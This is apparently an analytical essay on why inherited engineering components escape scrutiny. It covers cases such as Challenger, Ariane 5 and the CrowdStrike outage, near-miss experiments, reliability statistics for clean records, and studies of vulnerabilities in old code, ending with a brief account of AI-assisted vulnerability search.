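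Knowledge can fail to pass between teams even when the people who have it are still available. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated a brief signal, produced when the legs opened, as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres up. According to Leveson, engineers understood that the leg sensors produced such false signals, but the software requirements did not describe them. A programmer working from the requirements alone could not have known about them.

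Software reuse can cause the same difficulty with many assumptions at once. David Garlan, Robert Allen and John Ockerbloom described an example in *Architectural Mismatch* (1995). They wanted to build Aesop, a software design tool, mostly from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a system for passing messages between tools, and a mechanism for calling programs remotely. All four were well regarded, and the team expected to finish in six months with one person-year of work. The first version took two years and about five person-years, and it was large and slow.

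The packages worked, but each was built on assumptions about the rest of the system. More than one was written to run the main loop, the part of a program that waits for events and decides what to do next. That is sensible for a package used alone, but two main loops in one program will compete for control. Garlan and his colleagues called this kind of conflict architectural mismatch. They found other mismatches in assumptions about the form of data, the order of operations and how programmers would assemble the finished system.

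Aesop is only one project, so it cannot show how common such trouble is. Its developers knew they had a problem because the packages would not work together. Mismatches are more dangerous when the system appears to work. On Mars Climate Orbiter, people noticed and fixed the formatting errors because the files were unusable. The units error survived because the software could read the number and continue.

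### The advantage of hindsight

Boundary failures are easy to explain afterwards, which may make them seem more common or more avoidable than they are. Any failure in a complicated system involves several components, so an investigator can usually describe it as a problem between two of them. The Ariane 5 failure, for example, could be described as a coding error, a missing requirement or a mismatch between the guidance unit and the rocket. Leveson observes that in most of the five spacecraft accidents she studied, the components met their specifications and failed in combination. But the program that produced Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file broke its specification, so that accident was also an ordinary programming mistake.

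Teams also often leave interfaces undiscussed when nothing goes wrong. If teams on a normal project do not discuss 39 per cent of their interfaces, an investigator can probably find an undiscussed one near almost any fault. Sosa and colleagues link major setbacks on that engine to only two of the 70 strong interfaces that teams missed. Some of the others may have caused smaller losses, and missed weak interfaces typically reduced performance or durability slightly.

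A project cannot test every pair of components separately. A system of 54 components has 1,431 possible pairs, and doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Engineers have to choose which pairs to test before they know which will fail.

Criticizing a missing check relies less on hindsight if somebody had called for the check before the accident. The Mars Climate Orbiter specification already named the units, so comparing one real file with it would have been routine. The case for an earlier investigation of the discrepancies the navigators saw relies more on hindsight, because the board does not report how many similar discrepancies turn out to be harmless.

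The car study is less open to this objection because its researchers calculated every subsystem's deficit by the same method, from records engineers had made during design, and included subsystems with few repairs. They found a modest association, which is probably a better guide to the usual effects of neglected boundaries than the loss of a spacecraft.

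## Why does past success lower scrutiny?

The engineers who kept H3's old exciter knew about earlier faults in it but trusted its long flight record, so poor communication between teams cannot explain every missed check. People usually blame such decisions on complacency, meaning that engineers stop worrying about a part once it has worked for years. There are at least three other explanations, and each would call for a different remedy.

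### Four possible explanations

| Explanation | When scrutiny should fall | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| People read success as proof of safety | As successes build up, including lucky ones | A failure, or evidence that earlier successes were lucky |
| Unfamiliar things attract attention | When a part looks familiar, whatever its record | A new name, supplier or appearance |
| People fear breaking a part that works | When examining the part might mean changing it | A safe way to try changes and undo them |
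| People have lost the knowledge to question the part | When the original designers leave | Better records, or a call to the designers |

Researchers can rarely separate these explanations by studying a project's history, because the possible causes occur together. As a part ages, it builds up successes and becomes familiar, people grow reluctant to change it, and its designers retire. An experimenter can vary one of these factors and hold the others constant, for instance by giving two groups of reviewers the same drawings and telling only one group that the part has worked for ten years. Experiments on near misses come fairly close to this design.

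### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event that avoided failure by luck, so it is a warning as well as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organisations learn little from near misses because managers count them as successes.

Dillon and Tinsley first asked people, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave similar ratings after a near miss and a success, but significantly lower ones after a failure.

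A second set of studies tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants used a computer to enter a vehicle's daily operations and could consult estimates of the damage to its wheels. In one experiment, both groups saw the same failure data, but only one group read a final paragraph about a near miss (Dillon and Tinsley, online supplement). People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option because the risk felt lower to them.

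A careful person might reasonably lower their estimate of a risk a little after getting through a dangerous situation unharmed, since the outcome is some evidence that the situation was less dangerous than it looked. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that their participants felt safer without necessarily thinking failure had become less probable. They speculated that the feeling comes from association, whereas people work out probabilities by following rules.

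These experiments are the best evidence that success can make people bolder, because the researchers controlled who heard about the near miss. But the experiments measured risky choices in a simulation, with no real spacecraft at stake, rather than time spent on design reviews. The rating study does at least show that people who work on space missions also treat near misses as successes.

Related experiments had similar results. ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes an experiment in which about 100 people, many of them business students, decided whether to buy flood insurance for a house in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about earlier storms, another heard about a near miss the previous year, and the third about near misses in each of the past three seasons. The researchers concluded that people mistake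 the luck of a near miss for resilience.

The effect of a near miss also depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, calls these near misses "resilient" and contrasts them with "vulnerable" ones, which people see as disasters that almost happened. Resilient near misses lead people to take fewer precautions, but vulnerable ones encourage them to take more, according to Tinsley and colleagues. An engineer who finds a seal burned a third of the way through could see it as a seal that held or as one that had started to fail.

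AIHA calls the research "unequivocal", which is too strong because the same few people did much of it. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) provides some independent support from four further studies. Kirshner attributes the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, which is giving too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such things go wrong. These studies extend the original experiments rather than repeating them, and there seems to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026.

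### What launch organisations learn from failure

If success makes people less careful, organisations should improve more after failures than after successes. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, looked for this pattern in the worldwide orbital launch industry by comparing each launch's outcome with the number of earlier successes and failures at the same organisation. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. How much an organisation learned also depended on its earlier experience and on the size of the failure.

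A failure can teach more than a success because it can expose a particular weakness. *Lessons from Mistakes* describes Clementine, a spacecraft whose computer froze just after commanding a thruster to fire. A "watchdog" program should have stopped the thruster, but it ran on the frozen computer, so the spacecraft used up its fuel. Clementine's successful days in space could not have shown engineers this flaw. After the failure, engineers on a later mission, NEAR, built their watchdog into the hardware. NEAR's computer crashed in a similar way and its thrusters fired thousands of times, but the watchdog cut off each firing and the spacecraft survived.

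However, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a paper in a strategy journal, identifies a problem with the statistics. It lists Madsen and Desai's study among several that use running totals of successes and failures to predict the next outcome. The paper tests this method on simulated data in which each of 1,000 events has a 1 per cent chance of failure, regardless of what came before. The method usually finds statistically significant learning from failure, even though the data include no learning.

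The launches between one failure and the next are all successes, so each failure comes when the total of successes is at its highest for that run. In the statistical model, success therefore appears to cause failure. The failure then adds one to the total of failures and a new run of successes begins, so the organisation appears to have learned from the failure. Running totals also make the usual tests give significant results too often.

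The same paper uses a different method on data from more than 111,000 American liver transplants to test whether a patient's death within a day of surgery affected the next operation at the same hospital. It found no sign of learning from these deaths. If anything, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher after such a death, and the average risk was only about 1 per cent.

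None of this refutes Madsen and Desai. Their analysis differed from the simplest version of the method in ways that may have reduced the bias. A study of heart surgeons used similar running totals and found the opposite pattern, with surgeons doing better after their own successes and worse after their own failures, so the method does not always give the same answer. Transplants are also a poor comparison with rockets, because a hospital's operations were on average about nine days apart, whereas a launch organisation may spend months investigating a failure before it flies again.

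Still, Madsen and Desai's result is only weak evidence about scrutiny, because they measured whether launches succeeded, not how carefully anyone reviewed the rockets. Organisations may improve after a failure because the investigation finds a fault, even if they review their designs no more carefully than before.

### Cutting margins until something breaks

Success can also lead people to change the system being reviewed. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, called this process fine-tuning. When a system works repeatedly, people become used to it and more confident that it will work next time. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, adjust the system as they try to learn from experience, and these adjustments make success less likely. According to Starbuck and Milliken, this continues until a serious failure occurs.

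An example with invented numbers shows why a team might not notice the risk rising. Suppose a part fails on average once in 1,000 uses. After every ten successes, the team trims some material or drops a test, and each cut doubles the risk. The part has an 86 per cent chance of getting through its first 40 uses without a failure. If it does, its record looks excellent, but the next use is 16 times as risky as the first.

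Fine-tuning is often reasonable, because designers set margins when they know little about how a part will behave, and some margins turn out to be larger than necessary. A team that measures the remaining margin can stop cutting in time, so fine-tuning does not have to end in a serious failure. Starbuck and Milliken's theory is most convincing where a team's only feedback is whether the system worked, because one more success shows very little about how much margin is left.

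### Erosion and foam on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. O-rings had eroded on earlier flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, wrote that people had taken the success of those flights as evidence of safety. He thought they should have treated the erosion as a warning, because the O-rings were not designed to erode.

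The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". In a chapter for a NASA history of spaceflight (2006), she describes how engineers and managers accepted one departure from the design and then used that decision as precedent for the next. After each flight, engineers inspected the damage and calculated a safety margin, which showed that the design could tolerate more damage.

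Vaughan thinks the evidence made it easy to accept damage on the Shuttle. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so engineers believed they had solved the problem. Unusually bad damage seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so common that it looked like normal operation. Budgets and launch schedules also left little money or time to thoroughly analyze problems the Shuttle seemed to survive.

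On this account, the engineers kept inspecting the O-rings after each flight, but success changed how much erosion they would accept. The electronics on Genesis were lightly reviewed, but the O-rings had a different problem, which more hours of review might not have solved. Agreeing on a fixed erosion limit before the first flight would have been more useful.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. She worked from the commission's report, 160 interviews conducted for the commission, her own interviews and 122,000 pages of NASA material. This unusually large body of evidence for one accident makes her account of how people reasoned more credible than one based on a short summary of events.

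There are several reasons for caution, though:

- Part of Vaughan's explanation is NASA's culture, which is hard to define or measure. The political scientist Todd La Porte, writing in the same NASA volume, calls organisational culture a "slippery concept", although he also finds it useful.
- Some people had not accepted the risk. Allan McDonald, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, according to Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made*. His boss signed instead.
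- The investigation of the Columbia accident in 2003 is not independent support for the theory. It reached similar conclusions about foam that broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank, but Vaughan was on its staff and wrote most of the relevant chapter.

McDonald's refusal is a more serious problem for Vaughan's account than the vagueness of "culture". If past success had reassured everyone, nobody would have objected. Vaughan acknowledges a series of memos raising concerns about the O-rings, and she includes deference to hierarchy in her account of NASA's culture. But to the extent that managers overruled worried engineers, the decision to launch was a failure of authority as well as of perception.

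### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing it: tests in March, trust in an automatic checking program, and the success of four earlier updates of the same kind, one in March and three in April.

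CrowdStrike's software looks for signs of an attack by comparing a computer's activity with a set of rules, and the company can send out new rules without changing the program itself. In February it added a new kind of rule. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for that kind of rule listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the program supplied only 20.

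A clerk might check application forms against a rulebook that has rules for 21 answers, although the form has space for only 20. For months the last rule is "accept anything", so the clerk never looks for a twenty-first answer. When somebody changes that rule to require a particular answer, the clerk looks for one that is not there.

CrowdStrike's program read whatever was stored in memory after the twentieth item and tried to use it as an address. The address was invalid, and because the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

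The earlier updates had all used "accept anything" for the last item, as had the company's 12 automated test cases. The checking program missed the problem because it was built on the assumption that all 21 items would be available. The four successful updates were no evidence about this latent flaw because none of them had used the broken part. The new kind of rule was less than five months old, so trust based on past success can develop within months.

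But the successes may not have made much difference. CrowdStrike normally stress-tested one example of each new kind of rule and relied on the checking program for later ones. Under that procedure, the July update might well have gone out even if it had been the second rather than the fifth. CrowdStrike has since begun testing every new set of rules and releasing updates in stages, which should help whether the cause was overconfidence or a poor procedure.

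### Cases that success does not explain

The foam strike on Columbia is a poor example of past success lowering scrutiny. According to Vaughan, engineers expected launches to damage the heat-resistant tiles and planned for replacements while still designing the Shuttle. People therefore treated foam damage as a maintenance problem from the first flight, though later successes may have reinforced this view.

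Genesis is similar, because reviewers trusted largely new electronics labeled "heritage". In both cases people seem to have put something in a familiar category and given it the attention that category usually gets. This fits the idea that people notice what looks unfamiliar, although confidence carried over from older equipment could also explain either case.

Engineers probably kept Ariane 5's alignment software and H3's exciter partly because they feared breaking parts that worked. This fear better explains why they left the components unchanged than why they did not examine them, since they could have simulated Ariane 5's software on the new trajectory without altering it. Fear could still discourage examination indirectly, if engineers avoid looking for faults they would then have to fix.

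There is also some evidence that people lose the knowledge they need to question old tools. In the same NASA volume, the historian Alexander Brown discusses Crater, a computer model that Boeing engineers used to predict damage from foam. The engineers did not know the model's limits, and Brown blames this on computers, which hid the workings of calculations that engineers had once done by hand. Warning these engineers about complacency would not have taught them those limits.

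### The problem of hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was. Dillon and Tinsley's rating study shows how strongly an outcome can influence people's judgement of a manager. Accident investigators face the same difficulty, because they know from the start that the decision ended badly. Vaughan warns against this and tries to describe each decision as it looked at the time, but she chose which decisions to study after learning how they turned out.

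Starbuck and Milliken, Vaughan and CrowdStrike all started from a failure and worked backwards, so they proposed causes without testing them. The near-miss experiments largely avoid this problem because they compare groups the researchers set up in advance. Madsen and Desai could not control who failed, but they included successful launches as well as failures.

Accepted warnings on the Shuttle, like undiscussed interfaces on the jet engine, were common even when nothing went wrong. Vaughan notes that many parts showed anomalies on every mission. Showing that success had weakened NASA's judgement would also require knowing how often it accepted an anomaly and was right. NASA did stop flights for problems it considered a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, so a run of successes had not made it ignore every problem.

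Records made before anyone knows the outcome would be a better test. The trade magazine Design World reports on a study, co-authored by Madsen, that used a database of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. People were more likely to recognise near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders emphasised the project's importance. Leaders who care about safety may also run projects that keep better records, which could explain part of the result. But if the effect is real, reviewers are most likely to miss the warning in a lucky success on routine projects, where inherited parts also seem to need the least review.

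## How much does a clean record prove about a new use?

A run of successes is evidence, and its value can be calculated, though people may read too much into it. It supports a modest claim about further uses of the same kind and a much weaker one about use in different conditions.

### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a part has worked n times without failing, and p is its chance of failing in any one use. If the uses are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that would produce such a run only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

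p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers harm, and warn doctors not to conclude from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. Once n is above about 30, the bound is very close to 3/n.

For the exciter design that H3 inherited, which had flown 182 times by JAXA's count, the bound is 1.6 per cent. A part that failed once in every 61 uses would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of flying that many times without a failure. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean uses, far more than most rocket parts get. *Certified Control* (2021) reports a figure based on similar arithmetic: self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers.

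The true failure rate is probably well below the upper bound. After n uses without a failure, someone who initially thought every value of p equally likely should put the chance of failure in the next use at 1/(n + 2). After 182 successes that is 1 in 184, or about 0.5 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply the same rule to methods of writing software. If a method has produced five sufficiently reliable programs out of five, the rule gives a one-in-seven chance that the sixth will fall short.

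They also give a version for programs that run continuously. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t), again for someone with no other information. A program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a one-in-eleven chance of lasting another 10,000. Some aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. An engineer relying on the record alone would need a billion hours without a failure, which is more than 100,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion.

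Engineers have other information, such as design analysis and experience with similar products, and they can test many copies at once. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) adds that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But engineers then have to trust the simulation, and more hours of testing will not remove doubts about it.

### Independent uses in the same conditions

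These calculations assume that the uses were independent and took place in the same conditions, and that the next use will be like them. JAXA's 182 uses, for example, include exciters on both first-stage and second-stage engines. If half were on second stages, the bound for second-stage use alone would be 3.2 per cent.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful when parts come from one batch, or when one use closely resembles the last. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call it "only approximate, at best" for a safety monitor in a self-driving car, because the monitor's successive decisions may be connected. The problem is manageable, because Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, gives cautious bounds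 that do not need the assumption.

A record is harder to interpret when it omits the conditions of use. Suppose 180 of a part's 182 clean uses were in mild weather and two were in great heat. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1.6 per cent for all the uses together, but 78 per cent for the hot uses alone. Engineers planning to use the part mainly in heat would learn almost nothing from the long record, and they might not realise this if it gave only the total.

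Statisticians can correct for a different mix of conditions if they have the details. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* does this for systems whose tests did not match their actual use. But Salako and Muhammad found that when records do not distinguish types of failure, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to be conservative.

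### When the conditions change

A simple formula shows what happens when an inherited part goes into a new system:

p_new = (1 − c) × p_old + c × q

Here p_old is the chance of failure in the old conditions, c is the chance that the new use takes the part outside its operating envelope, and q is the chance that the part fails if it does. For example, if p_old is 0.005, roughly the estimate after 182 clean uses, and we guess that c is 0.1 and q is 0.3, then p_new is 0.0045 + 0.03, or 0.0345, about seven times p_old.

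Nearly nine-tenths of the new risk comes from the second term, about which the old record contains no information. Even if the part had been perfect in its old use, the risk in the new one would still be 3 per cent. Engineers would reduce their uncertainty more by comparing the old and new conditions to help estimate c, or by testing the part outside its old envelope to help estimate q.

The value c = 0.1 can describe two different situations. There may be one chance in ten that the whole application lies outside the envelope, so that every use is risky or none is. Or each use may have a one-in-ten chance of meeting an unusual condition, such as a very cold morning. The first use is equally risky either way, but later successes mean different things:

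- **The whole application may be outside the envelope.** Ten clean uses would reduce the estimated risk from 3.45 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, because a part with a 30 per cent chance of failing each time would probably have failed by then.
- **Each use may meet an unusual condition.** The part has a 70 per cent chance of getting through ten uses anyway, so ten successes show little. Ten tests carried out on cold mornings would be far more informative, since the part would have only a 3 per cent chance of passing them all.

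### Why software is the extreme case

A mechanical part usually shows some signs of strain near its limits. A shelf that has held 50 kilograms without bending will probably hold 51, and engineers can load a sample until it breaks to see how much margin it has. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events, which need not be more stressful than those it has already handled.

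The overflow in Ariane 5's guidance software was a fault of this kind. It could not happen on Ariane 4's trajectory but was certain to happen on Ariane 5's. In the formula, p_old is 0 and c and q are both 1, so even a million successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault.

Repeating the same use also adds little evidence when a program is deterministic. Such a program always does the same thing with the same inputs, so a thousand runs on one set of inputs provide no more evidence than a single run. Engineers can still speak of a program's failure rate, because nobody knows exactly which inputs it will receive, but that rate depends on where people use the program as well as on the program itself. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to use its record in one environment to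 predict its reliability in a different one.

A system can also be used for a long time with many of its faults undiscovered. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Most of these faults do no harm unless a new use makes the inputs that trigger them common.

### Carrying a record over to a changed system

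One response is to disregard the old record whenever anything changes. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes close to this. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) says the standard accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, and considers it reasonable to call this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record should still count for something, though it is hard to decide how much.

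*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates the highest expected chance of failure consistent with what an assessor believes. Suppose an old safety system fails once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that its replacement is no worse. The assessor hasn't said how bad the replacement could be otherwise, so in the worst case it always fails. With q set to 1 for that case, the formula above gives an expected chance of failure of 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10 per cent.

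That is very pessimistic, but a little testing makes a big difference. If the assessor also has a 1 per cent doubt about the old system's figure, the worst case is 11 per cent. After the new system passes ten realistic tests, the worst case falls to 0.5 per cent. A system that always fails would have failed the first test, so the most damaging remaining possibility is a system that fails about one time in ten and passed all ten tests by chance. After 1,000 clean tests, the worst case is close to 0.1 per cent, the failure rate assumed for the old system. More tests cannot push it below that figure unless the assessor allows that the old system might have had no faults.

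The assessor draws on both the old record and the new tests here. Ten tests alone would give a 95 per cent upper bound of 26 per cent, and the record alone gives an expected value of 11 per cent. The comparison is inexact because these are different measures, but it shows why reuse can be economical even when the record is insufficient by itself.

Salako and colleagues found a stranger result for a self-driving car that moves from one city to another, when the company is fairly confident that the second city is no harder than the first. At first, more clean miles in the first city reduce the number needed in the second, sometimes to zero, but beyond a certain point they increase it.

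This happens because an enormous clean record suggests that the car is almost perfect in the first city. The company has not ruled out a car that is almost perfect there and poor in the second city. In the worst case, all of the company's doubt is about such cars, so each extra clean mile makes them look more likely. This result concerns the worst case, and real cars may not behave like this, but it does mean that a longer record cannot replace a reason to think the two cities are alike.

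Engineers sometimes have good reason to trust a clean record in a new use. If they test a system in deliberately harsh conditions, and its actual use contains fewer of the situations that cause trouble, its failure rate in use should be no higher than in the tests. Salako and colleagues accept this argument but allow some doubt, because the engineers may have misjudged which situations are stressful.

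Small, gradual changes can help too. Littlewood and Strigini recommend them where the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. They warn that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another, and that fixing one software fault can introduce another.

In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini mention practitioners they respect who think nobody can put a meaningful probability on a design fault, and who fear that trying will encourage self-deception. That is a real danger, because c and q are often little more than guesses. But anyone who divides limited review hours between two parts is already judging which is riskier, and writing the numbers down at least lets other people challenge them.

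### Dividing the hours of review

Suppose a team has H hours to review one new part and one inherited part. The new part has a probability p₁ of containing a serious flaw and the inherited part has a probability p₂. If review finds flaws at a steady rate k, then after h hours the chance that a part still has an undetected flaw is p × e^(−kh). If failures in the two parts would be equally serious, the team should minimise

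p₁ × e^(−kh₁) + p₂ × e^(−kh₂), where h₁ + h₂ = H.

The best split is the one at which moving an hour from one part to the other would bring no benefit. An hour's value is k times the risk remaining in the part, so the remaining risks must be equal:

p₁ × e^(−kh₁) = p₂ × e^(−kh₂)

Taking logarithms gives the difference in hours:

h₁ − h₂ = ln(p₁/p₂)/k

Suppose H is 200 hours, k is 0.02 and p₁ is 0.20, so an hour of review has about a 2 per cent chance of finding a remaining flaw. If the team takes the inherited part's old failure rate as its risk, p₂ is 0.005 and the best split is 192 hours on the new part and 8 on the inherited one, a difference of 184 hours. If the change of use has raised p₂ to 0.0345, as in the earlier example, the best split is 144 hours on the new part and 56 on the inherited one, a difference of only 88 hours. All these inputs are invented, and the example assumes that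 review could find whatever flaw would make the inherited part fail.

The table shows the risk that remains under four ways of dividing the time. Because of rounding, some rows do not add up exactly.

| Hours on new and inherited parts | Risk left in new part | Risk left in inherited part | Total risk | Total if p₂ were really 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 0 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
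| 192 and 8 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 144 and 56 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 100 and 100 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

A team that relied on the old failure rate would think it had reduced the total risk to 0.9 per cent, but the actual risk would be 3.4 per cent. The best split of the hours would have reduced it to 2.2 per cent, and even an equal split would have been slightly better than the team's choice.

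New parts therefore deserve more review time, but usually not nearly all of it. With these values of H and k, the inherited part should get no review only if the new part is more than about 55 times as likely to contain a flaw. In this example, underestimating the inherited part's risk is also worse than overestimating it. Giving the part 8 hours when it needed 56 adds 1.1 percentage points to the total risk, while giving it 56 when it needed 8 adds 0.4.

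The team could reduce the risk further by first checking whether the conditions have changed. Suppose the application is either entirely inside or entirely outside the envelope, and the team could find out which in ten hours. Nine times in ten, it would learn that p₂ is 0.005 and spend almost all the remaining time on the new part. One time in ten, it would learn that p₂ is 0.3 and spend slightly more than half the remaining time on the inherited part. The average risk would fall to 1.6 per cent, even with only 190 hours left for the review.

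Real reviews will not follow the formula exactly. People tend to find the obvious flaws first, so k probably falls as the hours add up. Littlewood and Strigini show a similar pattern in tests of a command and control system, where running it nearly twelve times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. If engineers have already reviewed an inherited part, its remaining flaws may all be hard to find, unless the new use has created easier ones.

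The model also implies that a single failure in an inherited part is only weak evidence that reviewers neglected it. Under the best split of the team's time, the same risk remains in both parts, so about half of all failures would still begin in the inherited part. Under the mistaken split of 192 and 8 hours, the share would be 87 per cent.

If flaws in the inherited part took twice as long to find, perhaps because its documents were missing, the best split of review time would leave twice as much risk there as in the new part. Two-thirds of failures would then begin in the inherited part even if nobody had neglected it. Better evidence of neglect comes from what people knew beforehand and could have checked, such as the change in Ariane 5's trajectory.

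## What is found when old components are examined again?

A team needs to know how likely an inherited part is to contain a flaw in order to divide review time well, but usually it can only guess. Software is one field where researchers can measure this, because programmers record every change. When somebody finds a flaw, researchers can often trace the faulty lines to the date they were added. Most of this research concerns vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit.

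### Old code in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They followed its code from version 2.3, released in May 1998, through 14 later versions over seven and a half years. They worked out which version had introduced each of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time.

Of the 140 flaws, 87, or 62 per cent, were already present in version 2.3. At least 61 per cent of the lines in the final version had not changed since version 2.3, so the old code had no more than its share of the flaws.

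People had also had less time to find flaws in the newer code. Counting only vulnerabilities reported within four years of release, the original code had 5.8 per million lines, and code added or altered in the next seven versions had 6.2, a rate that can be calculated from the study's figures. The true gap may be wider, because the method counted some renamed files as new code, which made new code look safer than it was.

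Reports of flaws in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model that fitted the data suggested that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by the end, which would leave about 40. But Ozment and Schechter could not rule out that reports fell because fewer people were looking, since vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched or for how long.

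In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities. The number of known flaws per line fell in almost every release of OpenBSD. In newly written code it fluctuated without a clear trend, so OpenBSD seems to have become safer mainly because people kept removing old flaws. About a tenth of the flaws lasted more than seven years.

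### Google's case for concentrating on new code

Google (2024) makes a stronger claim for old code, estimating that code five years old has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Google did not get these figures by counting flaws in code of each age. It assumed that people find and fix flaws at a steady rate, in which case the density after t years falls by a factor of

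e^(t/L),

where L is the average number of years a flaw survives.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) examined 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects and found that the average flaw survived 4.1 years. Using that value for L gives a factor of 3.4 after five years. Flaws in Google's own projects average about 2.5 years, which gives a factor of 7.4.

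L includes only flaws that somebody has found and fixed, which weakens this calculation. Undiscovered flaws have no recorded lifetime, so the real average could be much longer. If it were ten years, five-year-old code would still have about 60% as many flaws as new code.

Android, Google's operating system for phones, provides better evidence. Many of its vulnerabilities were memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not. Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in languages that prevent most of these flaws, and left most of the old code in place. Between 2019 and 2024 the number of memory-safety flaws fell, and their share of Android's vulnerabilities dropped from 76 to 24 per cent, although most of the code was still in the older languages. Google accepts that its other work on the old code may have contributed. Even so, a team that had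 spent those years rewriting old code while still adding new code in unsafe languages would probably have done worse.

Flaws might also seem rare in old code because nobody looks there, an objection that Alexopoulos and colleagues consider. They say that security researchers have traditionally concentrated on newer, less tested code, which supports the claim that old parts get less attention. However, they doubt that people search old code very differently from even older code, and they did not measure this.

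They also give an example of old flaws surviving in code that people had searched. Two of the five longest-lived flaws in their most carefully dated data were in the part of Linux that handles USB devices. A researcher had tested that part with automatically generated inputs and reported a batch of flaws in 2017, then another in 2019 after resuming the work.

### Few flaws per line, but many lines

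The OpenBSD and Google findings are compatible, because a large body of old code can contain most of the flaws even if it has few flaws per line. For example, a program might have 10 million old lines with 2 flaws per million and 1 million new lines with 10 flaws per million. The old code would contain 20 flaws and the new code 10, even though the new code has five times as many flaws per line.

A reviewer who has time to read only a million lines should read new ones, which contain 10 flaws instead of 2. If the reviewer can read everything, most of the flaws found will be in the old code. Google's advice is therefore right when reviewers can read only a small part of the code, and it becomes less important as they can read more.

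OpenBSD's old code improved with age, though apparently more slowly than Google's figures suggest. If the fall from 58 reports to 28 had continued at the same pace, reports would have dropped by a factor of about 2.6 over five years. The comparison is rough because Ozment and Schechter found that a steady exponential decline did not fit their data well.

### What AI searches found in 2026

In 2026 AI systems made searching old code much cheaper. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic, the AI company where they work, used one of its models:

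1. The model scores each file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a vulnerability. Files that handle data from the internet or check users' identities score highly.
2. Separate copies of the model examine different files, starting with the highest scores.
3. Another copy checks whether each reported flaw is real and important.

This method ranks files for scrutiny by what their code does, so an old file that handles data from the internet goes near the top.

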